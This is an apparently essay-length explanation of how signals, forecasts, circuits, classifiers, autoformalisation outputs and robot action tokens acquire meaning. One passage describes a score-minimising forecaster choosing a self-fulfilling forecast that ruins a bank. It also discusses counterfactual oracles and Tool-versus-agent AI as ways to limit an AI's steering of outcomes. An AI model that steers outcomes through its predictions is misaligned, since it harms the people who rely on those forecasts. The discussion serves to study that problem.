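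Skyrms's *The flow of information in signaling games* defines the quantity of information in a signal by how far the signal changes the probabilities. Suppose a gauge sends a high voltage in a west wind, and a motor closes a vent when the voltage is high.

| | Probability before the signal | Probability given a high voltage | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wind is from the west | 0.5 | 1 | log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit |
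| The vent will close | 0.5 | 1 | log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit |

The signal carries 1 bit of information about the state and 1 bit about the act, so these numbers don't show whether it is a report or an order. Michael Franke's *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* describes the meanings that evolve in such signalling games as apparent hybrids of assertions and directives. The numbers also don't show whether the code works, because a gauge and motor that produce the wrong act every time get the same scores.

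Lewis suggested telling reports from orders by asking who has to use judgement. In his Paul Revere example, one lantern in a belfry stands for British troops setting out by land and two for troops setting out by sea, and Revere then does whatever seems best. The lanterns are reports because Revere has the discretion. They would be orders if the man in the belfry worked out what was best and Revere complied. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) raises two problems with this test. The test gives every signal in a system the same status, although a system can surely contain both kinds, and it treats discretion as all or nothing, although discretion comes in degrees.

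### Separating reports from orders

Simon Huttegger's *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* builds Lewis's idea into the game. Each player also chooses whether to deliberate, meaning to process information before sending or acting. In one state, the players score only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts at once, and the signal for that state counts as an imperative. In the other, they score only if the sender sends the signal at once and the receiver deliberates, and that signal counts as an indicative. One system can therefore contain both kinds of signal.

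Huttegger finds a similar ambiguity in animal calls. Vervets run up trees immediately when they hear the leopard call, and he reads that call as imperative. When they hear the snake call, they stand up and look around, so they still have to decide what to do. California ground squirrels seem to have one call for birds of prey and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes use the ground call for a distant bird and the bird call for a ground predator that is already close. Huttegger suggests that the calls may mark how urgent the danger is. Millikan would probably classify all of these calls as pushmi-pullyu representations, and the monkeys' behaviour alone doesn't show whose classification is right.

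Chen (2025) reports two criticisms of Huttegger's model in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*. Franke finds it odd to define the distinction between reports and orders by deliberation, because linguists studying a new language don't check who deliberated before speaking. Kevin Zollman points out that each signal in Huttegger's game still carries complete information about both the state and the act, whereas a report should be fully informative only about the state and an order only about the act.

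Zollman's own game creates this asymmetry by adding a second receiver. Suppose the greenhouse also has a vent in the east wall, and the vent facing the wind should always close while the other opens. The gauge has a separate line to each vent, so it can use either of two perfect codes.

| Wind | Shared code: west line, east line | Individual code: west line, east line | Result under both codes |
|---|---|---|---|
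| from the west | high, high | high, low | west vent closes, east vent opens |
| from the east | low, low | low, high | west vent opens, east vent closes |

Under the shared code, a high voltage on either line goes with a west wind, but one vent closes in response and the other opens. Averaged over the two vents, the signal carries 1 bit about the wind and nothing about the act, so Zollman counts it as a report. Under the individual code, a high voltage makes a vent close whichever way the wind is blowing. The signal carries 1 bit about the act and, for someone who doesn't know which line it is on, nothing about the wind, so it counts as an order.

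The west line carries the same voltages under both codes, and the west vent responds the same way. A technician who can see the weathervane, the west vent and a voltmeter on the west line therefore can't tell whether the signal is a report or an order in Zollman's sense. To find out, she has to look at the other consumer.

I also doubt that amounts of information can fully capture the difference. If the vent motor wears out and responds correctly to the signal only three times in four, the signal in the one-vent game still carries 1 bit about the wind but only about 0.19 bits about the act. By this measure, the signal has become more like a report, but all that has changed is that the motor has become less reliable.

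Chen objects that the signals in both games have no parts, whereas many languages openly mark the difference between indicatives and imperatives, as English does with "The door is closed" and "Close the door". In Chen's game each signal has two parts. In the codes that interest Chen, one part depends on a fact about the situation, and the other depends on whether the receiver must check a further fact, which the sender can't see, before acting. Chen interprets the second part as an imperative marker if no check is necessary, and as an indicative marker otherwise. Simulated players can learn such codes, but in about two thirds of the runs that ended in an optimal code, the parts had no separate meanings. Even when the parts do have separate meanings, a marker is imperative only because the receiver acts without checking the further fact, so someone who recorded only the signals would find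 two markers but couldn't tell which was imperative.

### Are motor commands predictions?

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about the signals the brain sends to the muscles. In the conventional view, these signals are commands. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, argue that they are predictions of proprioceptive input, which comes from receptors that register the state of the muscles and joints. Their theory is a form of *active inference*, in which perceiving and acting are two ways of reducing the mismatch between predicted and actual sensation.

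On this theory, a person reaches for a cup when the motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of what receptors in the arm would register if the arm were reaching. Circuits in the spinal cord compare this prediction with what the receptors actually register. Any difference activates motor neurons, which make the muscles contract until the difference disappears. The same reflex arc makes a knee jerk when a doctor taps it. The reflex makes the prediction true by moving the arm, whereas in perception a mismatch travels up to the brain and corrects the prediction.

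Adams and colleagues support the theory with anatomy. The connections that descend from the motor cortex are more like the visual system's top-down connections than its bottom-up ones, and according to the theory, the top-down connections carry predictions. This is evidence that the two pathways do similar work, but it doesn't show that the motor signal describes anything. Nicholas Shea argues in *Perception vs action* that the computations may be the same while the direction of fit differs. In perception the predictive state adjusts to the world, and in action it is a fixed target that the agent changes the world to match. By Millikan's standard, a signal is directive if its function is to make a reflex bring about what the signal represents, even if it has the form of a prediction. The theory's novelty is that the motor signal specifies sensations, and the reflex determines the muscle contractions.

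The reaching signal would also be an odd kind of prediction, because it would be false when the brain sent it and the arm's movement would then make it true. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* quotes the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who hold that predictions are true or false and that desires are neither. If they are right, a prediction can't also be a desire.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that a single state can't be both a belief and a desire. For a prediction to cause movement, the brain must give it a high *precision*, or weight, and give less weight to the incoming evidence that would correct it. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain would then have to stop tracking the hand until it arrives. But people do track their hands as they reach, and correct the movement midway if something disturbs it. Yon and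 colleagues also mention addiction, in which people can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong urge to take it. They accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but deny that this is true of every level.

Defenders of active inference have answered the critics in different ways. *Active inference and speech motor control* (Bradshaw, Press and Davis, 2026) describes one reply, which separates two kinds of error. A lower-level error, between the expected and current state, updates perception. A higher-level error, between an action's expected outcome and the desired one, drives the intention to act. This reply deals with the reaching case by giving beliefs and desires separate places in the model, which concedes much of what the critics wanted. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) explains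 motivation by predictions that take priority over others. *Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) argues that the dichotomy between belief and desire is unnecessary.

Experiments haven't settled the matter. Speech is a possible test case, because active inference requires speakers to rely on proprioception. But Bradshaw and colleagues note that the anaesthetics in the relevant studies probably dulled touch and left proprioception intact. They also explain that, under the theory, the brain of someone watching another person move generates the same predictions as if the observer were moving, including proprioceptive ones. It gives the proprioceptive predictions too little weight to trigger reflexes. A scientist who recorded only the content of the predictions couldn't tell whether the person was acting or watching.

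### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Flexible intentions* calls active inference a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary forecasts can be self-fulfilling too, and they need no muscles, only readers.

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). When the forecast has no effect on p, the expected score is lowest at f = p, so a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*.

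Suppose a website publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.1. If it is 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.9.

| Published forecast | Probability of failure after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 |
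| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 |

Both forecasts are accurate and have the same expected score, so neither accuracy nor the scoring rule favours one over the other. But whoever chooses between them also chooses whether the bank will probably survive. If the panic were a little worse, so that the bank failed with probability 0.95, a forecast of 0.95 would have an expected score of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The scoring rule would then favour that forecast, and a forecaster that only minimised its expected score would choose it and probably ruin the bank.

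Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such cases. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that arise when people use it. They call it *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss of any model when each is scored on the data its own use produces. With the worse panic, 0.1 and 0.95 are both stable, but only 0.95 is optimal.

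The optimal forecast can also differ from every stable one. If the probability of failure rises with the forecast f as 0.1 + 0.6f, the only accurate forecast is 0.25, and its expected score is 0.1875, where lower is better. But a forecast of 0 leads to a failure probability of 0.1 and an expected score of 0.1, so the forecaster does better by publishing an inaccurate forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that this is a general problem. For yes-or-no events, they found scoring rules that bring the optimal forecast arbitrarily close to an accurate one, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. They proved that no such rules exist for events with more than two outcomes.

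The forecast a system settles on depends on how its developers train it. Suppose they repeatedly replace the forecast with the failure rate that followed it. A forecast that starts at 0 moves to 0.1, then 0.16, then 0.196, and approaches the accurate figure of 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if the loss function is well behaved and the world doesn't react too strongly to the model. If the developers instead publish many different forecasts and keep the one that scores best, they end up at 0. In a later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first way of getting a low loss learning and the second steering.

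A forecast can change the outcome and still be a description rather than an order. If the website publishes a 0.9 probability of failure and banks in this position turn out to fail only half the time, the forecast was wrong, and the bank did not disobey an order. But because the forecast affects the outcome, accuracy no longer determines a single forecast, so something else has to, and that may be a goal.

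In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) proposed a way to remove the incentive to steer outcomes from an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. In a small, random share of cases, a mechanism hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. In all other cases, people read the answer, but it doesn't affect the score. An oracle that maximises its score should then answer as if nobody will read the answer, so they call it a *counterfactual oracle*.

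If the bank would fail with probability 0.15 when nobody publishes a prediction, the counterfactual oracle's best answer is 0.15. Publishing that answer keeps depositors calm and lowers the probability to 0.1, so the error is small. But if depositors are already nervous and the probability without a published prediction is 0.6, the oracle's best answer is 0.6, and publishing it raises the probability to 0.9. The oracle has no incentive to cause a panic, but publishing its answer still causes one. The method also needs questions whose answers people can check later without having seen the oracle's prediction.

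### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. He argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that it had neglected a safer kind of system, which he called a tool. As he defined them, tools and agents differ in where their output goes. An agent calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route but doesn't drive the car.

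Eliezer Yudkowsky, answering for the Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that a powerful planner isn't safe just because a person reads its plans. A plan can have far more consequences than anyone can check, so the planner has to select which consequences to show, and selecting the ones that matter requires a good model of what people care about.

Karnofsky's definition illustrates the same-output argument clearly, because his tool and agent do the same calculation and differ in what happens next. Nobody can therefore certify a system as a tool by examining its recommendations. A system can also stop being a tool without changing. A driver who takes every turn the map suggests becomes the software's actuator, and the car goes where it would have gone if the software had been steering. The driver can still refuse to turn into a river, and being able to refuse is most of what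 makes the tool safer. But as Yudkowsky argued, this protects her only against mistakes she can see.

### Evidence beyond the output

The most direct evidence comes from tracing the output to its consumer. In the greenhouse, the observer can follow the wire to see whether it ends at a relay or a memory cell. She may have to trace past the memory cell, because what it stores can later control a motor. If a script reads the diary at midnight and turns on the heater after three cold hours, the record has a directive use that nobody would see by inspecting the cell. She may also have to follow more than one wire, as the technician with the two vents would.

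An observer can find out what the output does by disconnecting the wire. If the greenhouse then gets colder at night, the output was helping to heat it. If the only change is a gap in the diary, it wasn't. Brains may do something similar. Millikan cites the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod's suggestion that people imagine a movement without making it by inhibiting the normal connections to the motor pathways. If so, the same inner state can direct a movement when those connections are open and picture one when they are inhibited. But having an effect isn't enough to make an output an order. Keeping the bank forecast from its readers might save the bank, even though the forecast is a description.

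Anscombe's lists suggest a better experiment, which is to create a mismatch between the output and the world and see which one the system tries to change. Suppose someone holds a person's arm still during a reach. If the signal from the brain persists while the muscles keep pulling, the signal is acting as a target. If it changes to fit the arm's actual position, it is acting as a description. The same test can separate a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from one that sets it, even when both output 18. If the day turns out colder, the predicting program revises its model, while the program that sets the temperature turns up the heat.

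To run this test, though, the observer needs some idea of what the output is about. If theQcontent of the wire to the heater relay is "it is below 10 °C", the wire changes to fit the world, since its voltage drops once the air warms up. If its content is "heater on", the wire stays at five volts when the heating element burns out and the greenhouse freezes, and the owner fixes the mismatch by replacing the heater. The test gives a clear answer for each content, but the observer had to supply both contents herself.

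## How do engineers fix what an output means?

An engineer who finds an unfamiliar wire in the greenhouse normally looks up its specification rather than experimenting on it. Somebody has usually written down which voltages count, what they stand for and how the part at the other end responds, and the makers of both parts have agreed to follow the document. This convention fixes what the signal means, and it works so well that most people who use computers never notice that the meaning had to be fixed. But the convention has to cover every case that comes up, and both ends have to follow it.

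### Which voltages count as 1?

The conventions start with the voltages. Transistor-transistor logic (TTL) is a family of circuits that run on a 5-volt supply, and the SN7400 is a TTL chip with four two-input gates. Its data sheet, Texas Instruments' *SNx400, SNx4LS00, and SNx4S00 Quadruple 2-Input Positive-NAND Gates* (1983), sets one pair of limits for the voltages a gate produces and a looser pair for the voltages it must recognise.

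| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.4 volts or less | 2.4 volts or more |
| Input | 0.8 volts or less | 2 volts or more |

The difference between the rows is the *noise margin*. It is 0.4 volts on each side, which matches the figure Shelton (2015) lists for standard TTL. If interference lowers a high output of 2.4 volts by 0.3 volts, the next gate receives 2.1 volts and still treats it as high. That gate then produces a new voltage within the output limits, so small losses don't build up along a chain of gates.

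A TTL input between 0.8 and 2 volts counts as neither high nor low. LibreTexts' *Logic Signal Voltage Levels* explains that no manufacturer guarantees how a gate will respond to it. TTL designers avoid the ambiguity of Shagrir's three-level gate by giving this middle range no meaning and making sure signals cross it only while switching.

The limits hold only under stated conditions, including how many inputs are connected to the output. At the low level, an SN7400 output can absorb 16 milliamps while staying at or below 0.4 volts, and each connected SN7400 input can add up to 1.6 milliamps. At the high level, the output can supply 0.4 milliamps, and each input can draw up to 0.04. Both limits allow at most ten inputs. With an eleventh, the voltage may drift out of its range even though the convention hasn't changed.

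Parts from different families may also follow different conventions. *"TTL Compatible" Inputs in CMOS Devices*, from the NASA Office of Logic Design, warns that some inputs made with another technology, CMOS, don't meet the TTL limits. One of its examples is a set of radiation-hardened chips that engineers developed for the Galileo spacecraft as pin-for-pin replacements for older parts. Many CMOS inputs need 3.5 volts for a high level. If one of them receives a TTL output of 2.4 volts, the signal is high according to the sender's data sheet but not the receiver's.

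A table in the SN7400 data sheet describes what each gate does in terms of H and L. The output is L when both inputs are H, and H otherwise. *Understanding and Interpreting Standard-Logic Data Sheets* (Nolan, Soltero and Rao, 2002) explains that these letters stand for high and low voltage levels. The table would therefore be correct whichever level stood for 1. The data sheet's voltage limits determine which voltages count as high or low, and the word "positive" in "positive-NAND" specifies that high stands for 1. If low stood for 1, the same chip would contain NOR gates, by the duality between AND and OR.

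The second convention can differ from pin to pin. Nolan and colleagues work through the table for a shift register, a chip that stores four bits and moves them along one place at a time. When its "clear" input is low, all four outputs go low whatever the other inputs are. When "clear" is high, the guide describes it as "inactive". Engineers call an input like this *active-low*. A low voltage on one of the chip's data pins is a 0 to be stored, but on the "clear" pin it erases all four bits. A technician who assumed that high always means "yes" would think the register was being cleared whenever it was holding its data.

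### From stored bits to numbers

Knowing which voltages are 1s still doesn't tell us what a row of 1s and 0s stands for. Take the eight bits 11001000. If the places are worth 128, 64, 32 and so on down to 1, the bits stand for 128 + 64 + 8 = 200. In *two's complement*, the usual way to store negative numbers, the leftmost place is worth −128 instead, so the same bits stand for −128 + 64 + 8 = −56. In one common text encoding, they stand for the letter È. The memory chip is in the same state in all three cases.

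Hoare's *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations* (1972) showed programmers how to make such a map explicit and use it in proofs. An *abstraction function* maps each stored state to the abstract value it stands for. Suppose a program records which greenhouse benches need water as a list of bench numbers. The lists (3, 7) and (7, 3) both stand for the set {3, 7}, so the function maps many stored states to one value.

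The program also has a routine that adds a bench by putting its number at the end of the list, unless the number is already there. To prove the routine correct, one shows that two routes lead to the same result. The first route runs the routine and then applies the abstraction function, A, to the new list. The second applies A to the old list and then adds the bench to the resulting set. For every list s and bench n, the requirement is

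A(add(s, n)) = A(s) ∪ {n}.

The convention has to exclude some stored states. Suppose another routine removes a bench by deleting the first occurrence of its number. If the list were (3, 7, 3), removing bench 3 would leave (7, 3), which stands for {3, 7} instead of {7}. The proof therefore needs a rule that no number occurs twice, and every routine has to preserve it. Like an input of 1.4 volts, a list with a repeat can exist, but the convention excludes it.

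A proof of this kind depends on choosing the right map. If the list is meant to count requests for water, two requests for bench 3 should both appear. The adding routine is then wrong because it discards the second, even though the code and every list it produces are unchanged.

### Encode, run, decode, compare

Hoare's function starts from stored data, which is already an interpretation of voltages. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, extended the same idea of two routes down to the physical device. Their example is a computer that adds the binary numbers 01 and 10:

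1. The user encodes the numbers as voltages in two parts of the machine.
2. The voltages change according to the physics of the circuit.
3. The user decodes the final voltages as a number.
4. Someone who wants to check the machine works out the sum by hand, gets 11, and compares.

If the physical route and the abstract route end at the same answer, or close enough for the purpose, the diagram of the two routes *commutes*. In everyday use nobody takes the fourth step, since we use computers to get answers we don't already know. Horsman and colleagues therefore require a well-tested theory of the device before it can serve as a computer. Decoding depends on that theory. They mention the OPERA experiment, whose physicists announced in 2011 that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The theory of the apparatus didn't allow for the way a cable was connected, so the physicists assigned the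 wrong times to real detections.

*When does a control system compute?* (2026) points out that when the routes disagree, a scientist debugs the abstract model, whereas a computer engineer debugs the physical system, including how she feeds in the data and represents the output. The scientist is like Anscombe's detective, and the engineer is like Anscombe's shopper.

This check can help us find the right map by ruling out some of the others. Suppose a circuit adds 00001010, which is 10, to 11001000 and produces 11010010. The table shows three ways to read these numbers. In "sign and magnitude", the leftmost bit gives the sign and the other seven give the size.

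| Reading | Start | Correct sum | What the output stands for | Do the routes agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binary | 200 | 210 | 210 | yes |
| Two's complement | −56 | −46 | −46 | yes |
| Sign and magnitude | −72 | −62 | −82 | no |

The circuit doesn't add numbers in sign and magnitude, but its behavior fits both of the other readings. Horsman and colleagues accept this kind of result and note that decoding the final state differently can change which computation the whole system performs.

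A program gives more evidence when it does something besides adding. If it checks whether the stored number is below 100, the answer should be no for 200 and yes for −56. Many processors have separate comparison instructions for the two readings, and the one a program uses shows which reading the programmer intended.

Even a correct number still has to be mapped to the quantity it represents. Horsman and colleagues imagine six friends who use a calculator app to split a £50 restaurant bill. The friends turn the problem into 50 ÷ 6. The app displays 8.33, and only the friends connect this figure with pounds.

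### The wrong units

NASA lost a spacecraft through a mistake in this last map. The Mars Climate Orbiter steadied itself with spinning wheels and occasionally fired thrusters to shed the momentum that built up in them. Each firing changed its course slightly. A program on the ground calculated these pushes and wrote them to a file, which the navigators used to model the trajectory. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the file gave the pushes in pound-force seconds, but the navigators took them to be in newton seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push recorded as 10 was really about 44.5 newton seconds, but the navigators' model treated it as 10 newton seconds.

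A single error of this size was harmless, but the firings came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected because sunlight on the craft's lopsided solar array kept building up momentum. The errors accumulated over nine months. The navigators had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest. In the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before the braking burn it fell to as little as 110 km. The orbiter could survive a pass at 80 km. Calculations after the loss put the actual altitude at 57 km.

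Who made the mistake depends on what fixed the meaning of the numbers. *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, an early statement from JPL, the laboratory that managed the mission, reported that one team used English units and the other used metric. This describes two interpretation maps but does not identify either as correct. The board could place the root cause in the file because the interface documents required metric units. On this view, the documents determined what the numbers meant, whatever the programmers intended.

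Nobody could have found the error from the file alone, since 10 is a valid number of newton seconds. But after the firings, the frequency shift in the spacecraft's radio signal didn't match the model's prediction, and one way of estimating the trajectory consistently put the flight path closer to the planet than others did. Both were signs that the abstract and physical routes disagreed. Engineers reported the first discrepancy only informally, and nobody resolved the second. The board listed eight contributing causes besides the units, including poor communication and an understaffed navigation team.

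### Labels and probabilities

In a trained system, engineers write only part of the map, and training supplies the rest. Suppose a camera in the greenhouse sends pictures of leaves to a neural network that sorts them into three classes. Its three output units each produce a score, and a function called *softmax* converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.07, 0.03 and 0.9. The network contains no names for the classes. A separate label file lists "healthy", "mildew" and "blight" in that order, and the software displays "blight" because the third number is the largest.

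The order of the outputs is arbitrary. Suppose the last layer computes its scores as z = Wh + b, where h is the previous layer's activity. If an engineer applies a permutation P to the rows of W and the entries of b, the scores become Pz, and softmax(Pz) = P softmax(z). If she rearranges the label file in the same way, "blight" still gets 0.9 and nobody can tell the difference from outside. There are 3! = 6 such arrangements for three classes, and 1,000! for a thousand. But if she shifts only the names in the file by one place, the display will be wrong about every leaf that the network classifies correctly.

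If the label file were lost, someone who can recognise blight could recover the third unit's label by showing the network a few diseased leaves and seeing which number rises. This would work because training has made that unit's number rise for pictures that people had labelled "blight". The unit might still be responding to something else those pictures had in common, such as wet glass in the background. The test also wouldn't show whether the output is a report or an instruction, since the names in the file could just as well have been "leave alone", "prune" and "spray".

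The label file doesn't specify how to read the 0.9 either. Adding up to 1 doesn't make the outputs probabilities, since any positive numbers will do so if divided by their total. Reading the 0.9 as a probability would be justified if the classifier were *calibrated*, meaning that for every value of p, a share p of the leaves given a probability p of blight really have it. Suppose 1,000 leaves get an output close to 0.9 and a laboratory finds blight on only 720 of them. The classifier is overconfident, and we should read its 0.9 on these leaves as 0.72. Training with a proper scoring rule encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it. Engineers can often improve calibration afterwards by dividing all the scores by a constant before softmax, which changes the probabilities but not their order.

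A calibrated classifier can still be uninformative. If half of all leaves have blight, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every leaf is perfectly calibrated and useless. Calibration also doesn't carry over to a place where blight is more or less common. Suppose a classifier is calibrated in a greenhouse where half the leaves have blight. The odds of blight are even before the picture is taken into account, and an output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the picture has multiplied the odds by 9. Now suppose the same classifier is used in a second greenhouse, where blight looks the same but only one leaf in ten has it. The odds there start at 1 to 9, and the same picture raises them to 9 to 9, so leaves with an output of 0.9 have blight only half the time.

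### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematicians have something closer to a complete, fixed map from output text to statements. They can write statements and proofs in a formal language using a program called a *proof assistant*. In Lean, a proof assistant, each statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type, so a small trusted program called the kernel can check proofs by checking types. Once the versions of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, are fixed, the same text always yields the same formal statement. The kernel follows rules about symbols, like the man in Searle's room, but its rules are public and don't depend on a reader's judgement.

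The formal statement may still not be the one that somebody meant. This matters most in *autoformalisation*, in which an AI model translates ordinary mathematical English into a formal language. Lean can confirm that the model's statement is well formed and that a proof proves it, but can't check it against the English. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a textbook claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook takes for granted that the matrices have inverses. The Lean version looks like a word-for-word translation, but it doesn't include that assumption. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix, so the set that contains only the zero matrix meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity.

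In another case, a theorem gave two conditions under which a function has a logarithm. The Lean version of the second condition was always true, so the translated theorem was much stronger than the original, and false. Lean accepted both translations because a false statement can still be well formed.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without the proofs. They accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning that it was well-formed Lean code, and if two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. In the last two rows of the table, only GPT-5.2 scored faithfulness.

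| Translator | Compiled | Accepted | Rejections that were real translation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 with search and Lean feedback | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

In the second row, almost a third of the statements compiled but failed the faithfulness test, and human reviewers confirmed most of these failures. Much of the problem came from the feedback. When GPT-5.2 could see Lean's error messages and try again, the number of statements that compiled rose from 54 to 203 and the number accepted rose from 45 to 127, but the number that compiled but failed the test also rose, from 9 to 76. A system can remove the errors by changing what the statement says. With feedback, 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps were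 accepted, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24, though part of that drop is probably because harder statements take more steps.

Specialised translation models did worse, with 10.1% to 13.8% of their translations accepted. The two newest models did far better than all the others, but they may have seen the statements in training, because the textbooks are freely available online. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted from these two models, so their true error rate is unknown. Claude Opus 5.5 also did the first round of reviewing, so it helped grade its own work.

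### How far to trust the judge

The judges' verdicts are also outputs, so someone has to check what they mean. In an audit of a different system's translations, a majority of human reviewers agreed with 44 of the judges' 46 acceptances. Over the whole sample of 59, the two-judge test matched the human majority 54 times, while LeanScorer, an automatic method from 2025, matched it 45 times. Counting how often a verdict is right is the same kind of test as counting blighted leaves, although the verdicts aren't probabilities.

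A judge's rejections raise the same problem as the second greenhouse. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of these and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of these and 99 good ones, so only 8% are real errors. Zhang and colleagues think rejection was good evidence of a translation error when weak systems did the translating, but with the newest models it is mostly evidence of a mistake by the judge. In one case, GPT-5.2 scored two essentially identical translations 10 and 2.

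More detailed checking can help. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a model give separate scores for whether a translation keeps the same objects, the direction of each implication and the order of words like "every" and "some". The order matters because "every lock has a key that opens it" and "some key opens every lock" are different claims, and Lean would accept either. A translation passes only if each critical score is high enough, so getting the objects right can't make up for a reversed implication. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) matches pieces of the English to pieces of the Lean code and labels each match. It also uses surrounding text, definitions and unstated assumptions, which a checker would need to catch the matrix error.

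Lean can do part of the checking if there are two formal statements to compare. Zhang and colleagues took 40 translations that an expert had approved and tested whether other accepted translations of the same sentences were equivalent to them. Lean proved equivalence for 113 of 183 pairs, including 67 whose wording differed, and the proof search ended without a result for the other 70. The expert still had to compare the first translation of each sentence with the English.

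People don't always agree on that comparison. One textbook sentence states that a map between algebraic structures is a homomorphism (it respects multiplication) and injective (it never sends two different elements to the same place). The Lean translation states only that the map is injective, because it uses a Mathlib object whose type already guarantees that the map is a homomorphism. Both AI judges gave the translation 10. One of the three human reviewers accepted it, and the other two rejected it for leaving out half the claim.

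## How do robots and software agents separate actions from predictions and text?

Many AI systems now send several kinds of output through one channel, so the same number can be part of an answer at one moment and move a robot's arm at the next. Their builders need a rule for sorting the outputs and a program that applies it, whereas a chip's data sheet can give each pin a single job.

### Movements written as text

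Google DeepMind's RT-2 is a robot controller that outputs its movements as text. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started from vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, and trained them to move a robot arm as well. They called the result a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). The training data combined recordings of 13 robots in an office kitchen with web images paired with captions and questions, so one network learned both to answer questions and to move an arm.

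An RT-2 action has eight parts. The first ends the attempt, the next three shift the gripper along the x, y and z axes, the next three rotate it, and the last opens or closes it. RT-2 divides the range of every part except the first into 256 equal bins and writes one number per part, in that order. The paper's example is "1 128 91 241 5 101 127".

That string has seven numbers, but it should have eight. If the gripper's number is missing from the end, then 128 is a shift along the x axis. If the number that ends the attempt is missing from the start, then 128 is a shift along the y axis. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone which one is missing, because each number's meaning depends on its position in the string.

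The developers built one version of RT-2 on a model called PaLM-E and made the 256 tokens that PaLM-E used least stand for bins instead. They built the other version on PaLI-X, which already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, and used those for the bins. In the PaLI-X version, the token "91" can either shift the gripper or answer a question about how many tomatoes are in a picture.

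The prompt separates actions from text. For a robot task, the software sends the model a camera image and asks, "what action should the robot take to [do the task]?" It lets the model choose only valid action tokens and passes the result to a decoder, which turns the bin numbers into a movement. Restricting the tokens guarantees that the decoder can use the output, but the movement may still be bad. For other prompts, the model can use its whole vocabulary, and a person reads the text.

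The same number can have both uses in a single task. RT-2 could follow instructions to place an object on a particular number, so a "3" in the instruction could stand for a numeral in front of the robot while a "3" in the output stood for an action bin.

### From a bin number to a movement

A bin number has no length in centimetres until the decoder has a range to divide. Suppose that the greenhouse has an arm for picking tomatoes, and that one step can shift its gripper by anything from −5 to 5 cm along the x axis. Each bin is then 10/256, or about 0.039 cm, wide. If the bins run from 0 to 255 and the decoder uses the middle of each, bin 91 stands for

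−5 + 91.5 × 10/256 ≈ −1.43 cm.

The next table gives the same calculation for three tokens and three arms, with made-up ranges.

| Token | Range −5 to 5 cm | Range −10 to 10 cm | Range −2 to 8 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | −1.43 cm | −2.85 cm | +1.57 cm |
| 128 | +0.02 cm | +0.04 cm | +3.02 cm |
| 241 | +4.43 cm | +8.87 cm | +7.43 cm |

The token 91 moves the second arm twice as far as the first, and it moves the third arm in the opposite direction.

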